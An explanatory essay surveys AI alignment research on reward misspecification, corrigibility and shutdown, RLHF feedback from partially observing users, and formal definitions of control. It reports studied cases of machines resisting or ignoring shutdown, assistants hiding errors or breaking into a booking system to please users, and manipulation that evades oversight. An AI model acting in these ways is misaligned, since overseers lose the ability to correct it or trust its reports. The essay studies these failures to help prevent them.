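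Researchers call this kind of mismatch between an agent's model and the truth "misspecification". As a precaution, a designer could let the agent consider that its hearing may be reversed, but if the agent thinks accurate and reversed hearing are equally likely, listening can't tell it which door is safe. A left signal is just as probable either way, so its belief stays at 0.5 and its best policy is to leave at once. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies the same difficulty for a machine that learns from people whose errors it can't anticipate. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a method by Evans and colleagues that works for some human-like errors, but the designer has to know which errors to expect.

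### When there is nothing left to learn

Even an accurate observation model stops supplying new information at some point. In *Problem of fully updated deference*, Yudkowsky considers what a machine does then. Suppose its belief b(θ) has stopped changing, because nothing it could still observe depends on θ. The expected total reward of a policy π is then

E[Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ)] = Σ_θ b(θ) · E_π[Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ)]

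= E_π[Σₜ R̄(sₜ, aₜ)], with R̄(s, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) R(s, a; θ)

The first line averages over the possible values of θ, and the second moves that average inside the total. Because nothing in R̄ is unknown, the machine now behaves exactly like one whose designer typed in R̄ as a fixed reward function, and it has the same reasons to resist correction.

Yudkowsky was responding to the hope that a machine would accept shutdown if it were uncertain about its goal. He imagines a machine with three candidate goals and people whose behaviour shows which is correct. To illustrate with invented numbers, the three goals are equally likely, and the machine achieves 100 if it pursues the correct one and 0 if it pursues a wrong one. If people switched the machine off and carried on without it, they would achieve 60.

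A machine that had to commit to one goal now would expect about 33, so it should let people switch it off. But it could stay on, watch people until it knows which goal is correct, and then pursue that goal for 100, like the robot in Shah's criticism of the off-switch game. A machine that foresees this has a reason to avoid shutdown even while it is still uncertain.

Yudkowsky argues that if the designers convinced the machine it could never work out the goal by watching people, it would lose its reason to defer to them. The machine expected people to do well without it because their behaviour follows the correct goal, but such behaviour would also reveal the goal. If nothing can resolve the uncertainty, the machine averages over the possible goals and maximises R̄.

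*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an Astral Codex Ten blog post about this dispute, gives a shorter illustration. Programmers announce that they have built an AI that optimises human preferences. The AI intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, and is unsure only about the colour. It has a good reason to ask people about colours, but none to ask whether they want paperclips.

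### A sign error and an ignored order

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming mistake can remove a machine's reason to obey. A human recommends actions, and the machine decides whether to follow the recommendation. The human's reward parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ. In 10% of cases, the programmers get a sign wrong, so the machine believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. The machine does not account for the possibility that its reward function might contain an error.

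| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, value to the faulty machine | 2 | 54 |

The faulty machine prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so nothing the human recommends can change its choice. In 5% of all cases, θ is 1 and the machine takes the risky action, which subtracts 2.5 from the average payoff. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human would do better without the machine.

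Suppose the human can order a shutdown after the machine has chosen the risky action but before the damage is done. The faulty machine ignores the order because it expects 54 from continuing. If the programmers hard-code obedience to shutdown orders, the human can get a positive average again. For example, she averages 0.9 if she always recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown whenever the machine does anything else. This works until the faulty machine finds a route to the risky outcome that avoids the off switch.

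Testing the machine's model before relying on it may not help. Carey discusses a proposal by Milli and colleagues in which a machine obeys the human for a trial period, and afterwards acts on its own judgement only if it predicted her choices well. He imagines a machine whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The machine predicts this combined action perfectly throughout the trial, then performs the bad version every time. If the good action was shutting down, the machine will never shut down. Carey therefore wants shutdown to depend on a small module that programmers can verify and that the rest of the machine has no incentive to remove or avoid.

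Rohin Shah replied to both Carey and Yudkowsky that the problems they describe arise only if the machine's beliefs about the reward are wrong. A machine with correct beliefs and nothing more to learn would already know that people don't like to be killed and do like to be happy. In the example with three goals, staying on really would be worth 100, and switching the machine off would waste 40. But suppose people want a fourth thing that the machine never considered, and its efforts are worth 0 to them. The machine would make the same calculation and still expect 100 from staying on, although shutdown would bring 60. Shah's reply is correct, but people want an off switch mainly for cases where the machine's beliefs are wrong.

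According to Shah's summary of *Human Compatible*, Russell's answer is that the machine should never assign zero probability to any hypothesis. It could start with simple hypotheses about what people want and add more complicated ones whenever the simple ones explain the evidence badly. Shah thought this could work in principle but might need too much computation in practice. He also didn't see how it would handle preferences that change over time.

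Russell's rule also covers only the prior. Shah noted that fully updated deference could be a problem if the observation model, rather than the prior, was wrong, though he wasn't sure that this was part of Yudkowsky's argument. The agent with reversed microphones never ruled out the safe door, but the probability it gave that door fell from 0.5 to 0.03 after two misleading signals. Listening for longer would usually have made it even more confident in the wrong door.

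These cases also make Christiano's definition of alignment harder to apply. On his definition, an assistant is aligned as long as it is trying to do what its user wants, even if it has false beliefs about what that is. Carey says a wrong prior could produce the same failures as his sign error. We could describe Carey's faulty machine as trying to help but badly misinformed, or as pursuing the wrong goal, and it would ignore the shutdown order either way.

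### Rewards that leave no trace

Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* includes an example in which the agent never finds out whether it chose the right action. Two hypotheses about the world predict the same observations whatever the agent does, but the first of two actions is best under one hypothesis and the second is best under the other. Suppose the right action gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, and the hypotheses are equally likely. Every policy then averages 0.5 per step for ever, while an agent that knew the truth would get 1.

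We could instead score the agent on the reward it expects, as POMDP theory does with ρ(b, a). Kosoy points out that this leaves a policy's expected value unchanged but hides the failure to learn. Both actions now have a value of 0.5, so the agent's measured shortfall is zero.

Her solution is to restrict what the reward can depend on. An "instrumental" reward function assigns rewards to states according to what the agent would observe if it tried various things. If no experiment can distinguish two states, they get the same reward. A lottery between two states gets the corresponding average of their rewards, because the agent can't distinguish the lottery from a single state with the same mixture of consequences.

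Kosoy proves that for every reward function of this kind, there is an experiment whose result equals, on average, the reward for the state the agent was in when the experiment began. Running the experiment may interfere with getting the reward. She imagines a paperclip maximiser that pulls levers on a closed box to control machinery that shapes scrap metal inside. The maximiser can open a shutter to look, but this makes the machinery ruin the metal. It can learn which levers make paperclips by opening the shutter now and then, but to have any paperclips, it must leave the shutter closed most of the time and never see them.

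She also bounds how much an agent loses while it learns, when it sees the whole state but doesn't know what the state means. For example, a robot sorting gold and silver balls by weight can tell them apart by sight, but has to find out which metal is heavier. The bound requires experiments that finish, on average, within some fixed time.

The restriction excludes some reasonable goals. A bodyguard robot might need to save a person by blocking a bullet with its own body, which destroys the robot. If the robot observes nothing after its destruction, all the possible futures look the same to it, so an instrumental reward function must assign them equal value, whether or not the person lives. Similarly, an assistant that a user switches off for good could have no preference about what happens to her afterwards. Kosoy considers several ways around this, including giving up the guarantee that the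 agent can learn.

### Feedback from people who see only the log

Many developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of attempts at a task, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the chatbot to score well on that model. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the people see only part of each attempt.

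In the main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics cards. The user sees only a log. The drivers are worth 1 to her, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The assistant can also run the installation with a command that keeps error messages out of the log, and if it hides a failure this way, she loses a further r. When the log mentions only the drivers, she believes with probability p_H that the assistant hid a failure, and otherwise that it stopped after installing the drivers.

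Suppose r is 5, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and p_H is 0.2. She would value a log that mentions only the drivers at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −1 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 1 | 5 |

Training on her feedback therefore produces an assistant that hides errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation and show that it happens here whenever p_H is below 5/(5 + r), which is 0.5 in this case.

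More suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose p_H is 0.7 and CUDA succeeds only 20% of the time. The assistant should now stop after installing the drivers, but the user would value the log from an honest stop at −6. She would value an openly logged attempt at CUDA at −1, which is its true value. Training therefore favours the attempt, which leaves her 2 worse off than stopping would. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the assistant sacrifices real value to avoid making a bad impression. They prove that if the log depends only on what happened, any suboptimal policy that feedback favours over a truly optimal one must show at least one of these two faults.

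The learner could instead model what she believes when she judges a log. Sometimes this is enough to recover what she wants. But a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely when she sees that log, the learner can infer only their average value from her choices, which is 11. Her choices fit the true reward function, under which both are worth 11, but they fit equally well with one under which an ordinary success is worth 1 and a success with errors suppressed is worth 21. A learner that settled on the second would hide errors, and no amount of further feedback of this kind would correct it.

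Lang and colleagues tried this approach with simulated users in four settings where ordinary RLHF failed. The approach found the best policy in three of them, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. They also suggest letting people question the system about what it did, but people would then need a way to get reliable answers from it.

In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024), then working on AI safety at Google DeepMind, describes an everyday version. A user asks for a reservation at a restaurant that is full. The model breaks into the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees that she has a table and gives a thumbs up.

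Dragan worried that developers have no good way to turn what a model has learned about human disapproval into its objective. She was no longer much worried that the model wouldn't have learned it. Asking the model directly seemed promising, but she showed one that gave opposite answers to a moral question depending on whether the prompt asked for an explanation. A machine can therefore represent a variable well without that variable playing any part in what the machine pursues.

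### An aligned assistant that hides things

Lang's assistant hides errors because it was trained on a user's mistaken impressions. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an assistant with exactly the same reward as its user would ever restrict what the user sees.

In a reassuring example from Emmons and colleagues, an assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine that keeps no log, and succeeds half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only when the installation worked and averages 0.5, so the assistant reveals its failures. They prove that an assistant never needs to restrict what the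 user sees if it has no information that she lacks and the two of them follow an optimal pair of policies.

An assistant that does know more than the user may have to hide some facts to convey others. Suppose a user asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other software. If it can't send her a message, its best policy is to delete the incompatible versions from the list. This hides the fact that those versions are available, but a user who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the short list than from the full one.

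The assistant may also hide information from a user who makes mistakes. Suppose she must choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which setting is better. In this model, when the settings appear to differ in value by v, she picks the better one with probability eᵛ/(eᵛ + 1). After reading the manual, she chooses correctly 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is 7, for an average value of 3.86. After reading the summary, she expects a difference of 4, chooses correctly 98% of the time, and gets an average value of 3.93. The summary helps her by hiding when the difference is only 1. The advantage is small, and it depends on this model of human error.

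In the most troubling example, an assistant has too little evidence about what its user wants. She is choosing between two computers for a job, both built for ordinary processing. She has a weak preference between their processor brands and a strong preference, unknown to the assistant, between computers built for ordinary processing and those built for graphics. Since both machines are the same type, her choice would reveal only her brand preference. But the assistant will later have to choose between the two types for her, so it makes one of the machines look like a graphics machine and watches which one she picks. It misleads her about her options for her own benefit, to learn which type she prefers.

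Emmons and colleagues prove that this incentive disappears if the user can freely tell the assistant her preferences. It also disappears if she plays optimally, but she might then have to signal her preference through an agreed code, such as picking the first computer if she likes graphics machines. They consider this implausible. They expect interference to matter in practice even when the user and assistant can communicate, because doing so takes time and effort and sometimes leads to misunderstandings.

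They avoid calling any of this deception, because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still work out accurate probabilities, though real users rarely know that policy. An investigator who catches an assistant altering what its user sees can't conclude that it is working against the user. The assistant may share the user's reward exactly, or it may have learned that hiding errors gets better ratings.

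### When there may be no fact to learn

In the cases so far, there was a correct answer about what the user wants, even if the machine couldn't find it. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* describes cases in which there may not be one. People care about things like trees, friends, and whether someone who went missing ten years ago is living a happy life. These are latent variables in a person's model of the world rather than raw sense data, and she may never find out their values. She also cares about the things themselves rather than her estimates of them, since she wants other people to be happy, not just to look happy to her.

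A machine that serves her has to work out what these variables correspond to in the world, and sometimes they correspond to nothing. Wentworth gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, there is no fact about whether they are happy, so the machine could not compute her reward even from the position of every atom.

If the machine plans with the human's model of the world, it inherits her mistakes and predicts badly. But its own, more accurate model may not contain the variables she cares about. Improving the machine's model doesn't solve this problem, because the human's model is the one that is misspecified.

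Her behaviour can also mislead the machine about which variable matters. The person who overlooked a genocide because her pictures didn't show it would still give pictures of mass graves a low rating, so a machine could conclude that she only wants mass killings kept out of the news. It could ask her to rank its possible actions instead, but then she would have to predict each action's consequences. Some actions might not fit into her model of the world, just as genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's.

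Wentworth doubts that the problem is always solvable, but he doesn't think it is hopeless. "Tree" describes a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and an alien with a very different model of the world could still notice that studying one tree reveals something about others. Kosoy's instrumental reward functions avoid the problem by depending only on what an agent could observe, so they make sense in any model of the world. But somebody would first have to translate a person's values into that form, and she leaves open how.

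People's preferences may also fail to form a reward function, for example because they change over time. In Shah's summary of *Human Compatible*, one possible solution is for the machine to learn people's "meta-preferences" about which kinds of change are acceptable. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist optimally when preferences can change in response to what the machine does.

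Preferences can be inconsistent at a single moment too. Suppose a user choosing between pairs of holidays picks the beach over the city, the city over the mountains, and the mountains over the beach, each 80% of the time. The standard model of choice in RLHF gives each holiday one value and predicts her choices from the differences. No three values can produce this pattern. The closest fit makes all three equal and predicts that she will pick each option half the time. As her choices accumulate, the machine becomes more certain that she doesn't mind where she goes, although she has a clear preference in every pair. It may then book whichever holiday is easiest to arrange, even though there is always another she would have chosen over it 80% of the time.

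## Can alignment be defined as dependence on the human rather than as a kind of optimisation?

Russell's first principle ties the machine's objective to a person's preferences, whatever they turn out to be. This suggests testing whether the machine's objective would change if the person wanted something different and the rest of the world stayed the same. The fraudster and the assistant have identical numbers in their decision problems, but those numbers don't show whether an agent's objective depends on what the person wants.

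The test follows a causal graph, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

preference → objective → policy → actions

A person's preferences can also affect a machine by a route that bypasses its objective:

preference → her behaviour → the machine's observations → actions

Here, an assistant's "objective" means the score it would give each final outcome if it knew every relevant fact, including what its user wants. The condition is needed because an assistant that hasn't yet learned what its user wants can't respond when those wants change. Under this definition, it doesn't matter whether a modeller lists the user's preference under the reward function or under the state of the world.

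The table applies the test to the three agents with the two-door payoffs, and to two new ones.

| Agent | Outcome | Score if the person wants it | Score if she doesn't | Do its actions depend on what she wants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door-opener | the safe door is open | 10 | 10 | no |
| Assistant | a folder is gone | 10 | −100 | yes |
| Fraudster | the victim has paid | 10 | 10 | yes |
| Spiteful agent | a folder is gone | −10 | 100 | yes |
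| Fixed deleter | the first folder is gone | 10 | 10 | no |

The fraudster pays close attention to its victim's wishes, telling a lonely victim a story about romance and an indebted one a story about a lottery win. But its objective in both cases is to get the money, and that would be the same if the victim had been hoping to give the money away. The victim's wishes affect the fraudster's actions but not its objective, so a test that checked only whether its actions depend on those wishes would wrongly pass it.

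Dependence on the user isn't enough to make an agent aligned. The spiteful agent's objective depends on the user just as much as the assistant's does, but it gives every outcome the opposite score. The fixed deleter's objective is to remove the first folder, whatever the user wants. If she happens to want that too, it is only by luck that the deleter serves her perfectly.

We can repair the test by requiring the objective to match the person's for every preference she might have. Let u(w; θ) be how much she values outcome w when her preference is θ, and let G(w; θ) be the machine's score for it. The requirement is that, for every w and θ,

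G(w; θ) = k · u(w; θ) + c

where k is a positive number and k and c stay the same throughout. Among the five agents, only the assistant passes. So does Christiano's mistaken apple-buyer, who would have scored oranges higher had he known better.

The test depends on describing outcomes as ends rather than means. The fraudster's score for "tells the romance story" changes with its victim's wishes, because the story is only a way to get paid. The repaired test also requires a machine to share any preference its user might have, so an assistant that refused to help with a murder would fail. Nor does the test rule out manipulation. Setting the user's preference by hand overrides whatever produced it, including the machine's influence. A machine can therefore pass by talking its user into wanting something easy and then delivering it.

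The test is even harder to apply. An investigator would have to know the machine's objective, so she would face all the limits on identifying an objective from behaviour or memory. She also can't change what a real person wants while keeping everything else the same. Comparing users who want different things would show her only how those users affect the machine's actions.

### The missing link in trained systems

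Training splits the arrow from preference to objective into two steps. The person's preferences shape the training objective, and training on it produces whatever objective the system learns. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Abram Demski argues that nobody has a formal connection between the training objective and the learned one. When someone described a plan to shape a model's early goals only coarsely, for example by making it strongly prefer cooperation, Demski replied that even coarse shaping comes with few guarantees without such a connection.

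To state the problem mathematically, he needs an exact definition of a mesa-optimiser, a trained model that carries out its own search. He finds "internal search" too vague and lists four things researchers could measure instead:

- how accurately the system performs on cases outside its training
- the same accuracy, with more weight on cases where an error would matter most
- how much inference the system does once it is in use
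- whether the system explicitly represents goals

The first option drops optimisation. A strong enough guarantee of accuracy rules out a system that behaves well in training and turns harmful later, however it works internally. Ordinary accuracy isn't enough, because a system could make only one error in a million and make it at the worst possible moment. Demski adds the second option for this reason.

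Demski doubts that developers could avoid mesa-optimisers by preferring simple models. A model that predicts people already has to describe goals and planning, so a harmful version may need little extra code. Limiting computing time may not help either, because a system could spread a harmful calculation over months of normal work.

He also discusses a method that doesn't require anyone to recognise a mesa-optimiser. Developers keep, say, 100 candidate models, act on a prediction only when all of them agree, and otherwise ask a person. If at least one candidate is both harmless and always right, a harmful candidate can block an answer but can't choose what it is. Demski thinks other drawbacks make the method much less appealing. Even without them, the method doesn't establish that the person gave the right feedback.

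### Depending on the human's choices

Causal graphs also support exact definitions of dependence. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues use graphs with a node for the agent's decision, one or more for its utility, and others for the rest of the world. A policy responds to a variable X if changing X would change the decision in at least one situation. X has a "response incentive" if every optimal policy responds to it.

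Their example is a university that predicts applicants' grades. In their graph, race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the student's education and later grades. Gender affects none of these. The predictor can see each applicant's gender and school. Its best policy has to use the school, so race has a response incentive even though the predictor never sees it. Gender doesn't have one, because an optimal predictor can ignore it.

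They prove that whether a response incentive is possible depends only on the graph. The test first removes every arrow that brings the agent information it has no use for. A response incentive on X is possible exactly when a path of arrows still leads from X to the decision. If the university hides the school from the predictor, no path leads from race to the decision, so the incentive disappears.

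Dependence is a fault in this example, but Everitt and colleagues point out that we may want a machine to have an incentive to respond to its shutdown button. A response incentive is an exact version of the test that the fraudster passed, and it establishes only that a decision depends on a variable, not how. The fraudster has a response incentive for the victim's wishes, and the assistant and the spiteful agent both have one for the user's wishes.

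It also needs a definition of optimisation, because it refers to all optimal policies for a known utility. It assumes almost nothing about the human, who is just another part of the graph. The theorems cover a single decision and require the investigator to know the causal structure.

The same paper defines an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable X, which is possible when a path runs from the decision through X to the utility. This fills part of the gap about manipulation, because designers can use it to see that a recommender could gain clicks by changing its users' opinions. But if an assistant can influence what its user wants, and its reward depends on satisfying her, a path also runs through her preferences. Giving the assistant the same reward as its user therefore doesn't remove the incentive to change what she wants.

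### Keeping the human in control

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines a relation that doesn't mention the machine's objective. The machine first takes an action that may influence a person. She then tells it whether to shut down, and it either obeys or doesn't. H = 0 means she asks for shutdown, S = 0 means the machine and anything it has built shut down, and U is her utility, with 0 as a neutral level. A machine is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions.

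| Condition | Requirement | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | P(S = 0 \| do(H = 0)) = 1: if she were to ask for shutdown, it would always happen | ignoring her, or leaving copies running |
| Vigilance | she always asks for shutdown when, given what she can see, continuing is worse for her on average | deceiving her, or hiding what she needs to know |
| Caution | E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0: shutting down never leaves her below neutral on average | making itself indispensable |

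Together these guarantee that the machine doesn't leave her worse off than neutral on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutting down, she asks for shutdown and gets it. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. So

E[U] ≥ E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0

Any machine that harms her on average must therefore break at least one condition. The fraudster, for example, breaks the vigilance condition by keeping its victim from seeing that she should hang up.

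Carey and Everitt compare this with "shutdown alignment", which requires only that the machine shut down whenever it should, whether or not the human asks. In their example, talking to a chatbot is worth 1 to half its users and −1 to the rest. An honest, obedient chatbot averages 0.5, because the second group switches it off. Another chatbot manipulates users into giving the wrong instruction, then does the opposite. It also shuts down at the right times and averages 0.5, so it is shutdown aligned.

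The two chatbots differ if a user changes her mind. Suppose she stops caring about the conversation and just wants the chatbot to obey her. The manipulative chatbot is now worth −1 to her, while shutting it down would be worth 0.

Alex Turner called a machine "non-obstructive" if a person with different goals would still do at least as well with it running as with it shut down. This is close to the repaired test, which also changes what the person wants. Carey and Everitt prove that a machine is non-obstructive, for every change of preference that wouldn't make the person less vigilant, exactly when it is obedient and ensures vigilance. Their version checks how things turn out for the person, so it doesn't require identifying the machine's objective or even assuming that it has one.

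They chose a behavioural definition partly because people can test it without looking inside the machine. They note that the older idea of corrigibility also covers intentions, such as not *attempting* to deceive, and that defining corrigibility exactly would require a formal account of intent.

The definition captures control better than helpfulness. A machine that always switches itself off can meet all three conditions. A machine that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power can also meet them, if that person is better off overall. Some very helpful machines don't meet them. For example, the assistant that runs old-version code without asking gets its user the highest possible average payoff, but it isn't obedient because she can't stop it.

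The human in this model doesn't have to be rational, and the machine can be shutdown instructable for one person but not for another. But vigilance and caution both depend on her true utility function. Carey and Everitt admit that a designer who had that function could simply build a machine to maximise it. They suggest approximations, such as having other AI systems debate a plan in front of her or training the machine to favour reversible actions. It is unclear whether these are good enough, since the guarantee requires her to be vigilant every time.

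One of their theorems supports Russell's second principle. It concerns a cautious machine that reliably controls its own shutdown and doesn't always shut down. If the machine can be sure that continuing is right only when a vigilant person lets it continue, it must keep her vigilant and obey her to be shutdown aligned. The result no longer holds once the machine can work out alone whether continuing is right, as the manipulative chatbot does.

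### Doing no worse than the user alone

In March 2021 Vanessa Kosoy proposed a "Hippocratic principle": an AI shouldn't make things worse than they would be if the user handled them alone, judged by the user's own beliefs. Her formal version considers many possible universes υ. Each one fixes how the world works, how the user would act and what she values. With ζ as the AI's starting probabilities for these universes, the requirement is

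E_υ∼ζ[ max(0, V_user(υ, T) − V_AI(υ, T)) ] ≤ ε

V_user is the average value the user assigns to the situation at time T if she has been in control, and V_AI is the average value she assigns to it if the AI has been in control. ε is a small number. The inequality must hold for every rule for choosing T that is certain to stop eventually.

The maximum stops an AI from offsetting a loss in one universe with a gain in another. Suppose two universes are equally likely, and the AI leaves the user 10 better off in the first and 2 worse off in the second. She gains 4 on average, but the left-hand side is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is far too high if ε is small. Since the universes differ in what she values, an AI can't meet the requirement by serving her most likely preference and badly failing the others.

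An AI could meet this condition by always letting the user act. Kosoy's "Hippocratic timeline-driven learning" is meant to show that an AI can do better. Kosoy later noted that her first version wasn't entirely right, but Steven Byrnes explains the main idea in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*. The user and the AI share one keyboard, and at each step the AI either types or lets the user type. The user regularly reports a "timeline", which gives the chance that she will have succeeded or failed by various future times if she carries on alone.

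The AI learns what she tends to do and which actions later make her more optimistic. It then samples a few things she might plausibly do over the next hour and chooses the one that looks best. It can't consider every possible action and pick the one that raises her optimism most, because that action might impair her judgement. Suppose she correctly puts her chance of disaster in that hour at 1%. If the AI takes five samples, the chance that it chooses a disaster is at most 5%, even if disasters always look best to it. If the other 95% of cases bring a large enough improvement, she is better off on balance, and the AI can repeat the process.

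The time frame has to be short, such as an hour, because the AI is most useful for tasks the user would probably fail at. She may expect to fail eventually, but not in the next hour, so her next report is probably still reliable.

The requirement compares the results of two policies, so it needs no definition of optimisation or of the AI's goal. But it does assume that the human judges her near-term risks well, and that the AI has reliable, if incomplete, information about how she acts and what she values. Kosoy thinks every proposal of this kind has to assume that something is reliable. If a designer's mistakes could ruin a machine's alignment, they could also ruin its willingness to accept correction, unless we specify which parts are free of mistakes.

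Byrnes was suspicious of the approach because it seemed too easy. He agreed that a system would be safe if it accurately predicted the user's actions and later reports. But he expected any AI powerful enough to do this to pursue goals while it learned, so a proof of its accuracy would have to address inner alignment directly. Kosoy compared her approach to cryptography, where a proof covers every attack possible under its assumptions without listing them. She has a point about what a proof would achieve, but nobody yet has one for a system that powerful.

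### Following instructions and checking first

A less formal proposal is to build AI whose central goal is to follow an authorised user's instructions, and to have it describe any important action before taking it. Seth Herd calls this "do what I mean and check". For example, if a user asks for a cure for cancer and the AI proposes painlessly eliminating the human population, the user can object and the AI will look for another plan.

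Herd argues that this requires a much less detailed model of the user than pursuing her values does, because her immediate wants are easier to infer than her long-term ones. In the causal graph, her instruction comes between her preference and the machine's objective. If she asks for the wrong thing, the objective will be wrong too, but the check gives her a chance to notice. The design resembles the one Shah favoured in 2018, which combines a system that works out what we mean with a layer that obeys what we say.

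An observer can test whether the AI waits for approval without having to define optimisation. But whether waiting for approval protects the user depends on the AI describing its plan honestly and recognising which actions are important. The user also has to understand the plan well enough to object, which is much the same as being vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense. A user who would notice that a plan eliminates humanity might still miss a side effect mentioned deep in a long plan.

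How often the AI has to ask also matters. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) studies an agent that can consult a mentor and must avoid irreparable mistakes. In general, an agent that doesn't keep asking at a steady rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor is worth learning from, and its way of acting belongs to a class that an agent could learn in an ordinary setting where no mistake is catastrophic, the agent can ask less and less often while its average loss still shrinks towards zero.

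*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers estimating, while an AI is running, an upper limit on the probability that it will violate a given safety specification. A guardrail could then automatically block actions for which that limit is too high. But somebody has to write the specification, and if it leaves out something the user cares about, the guardrail could let through an action that harms her.
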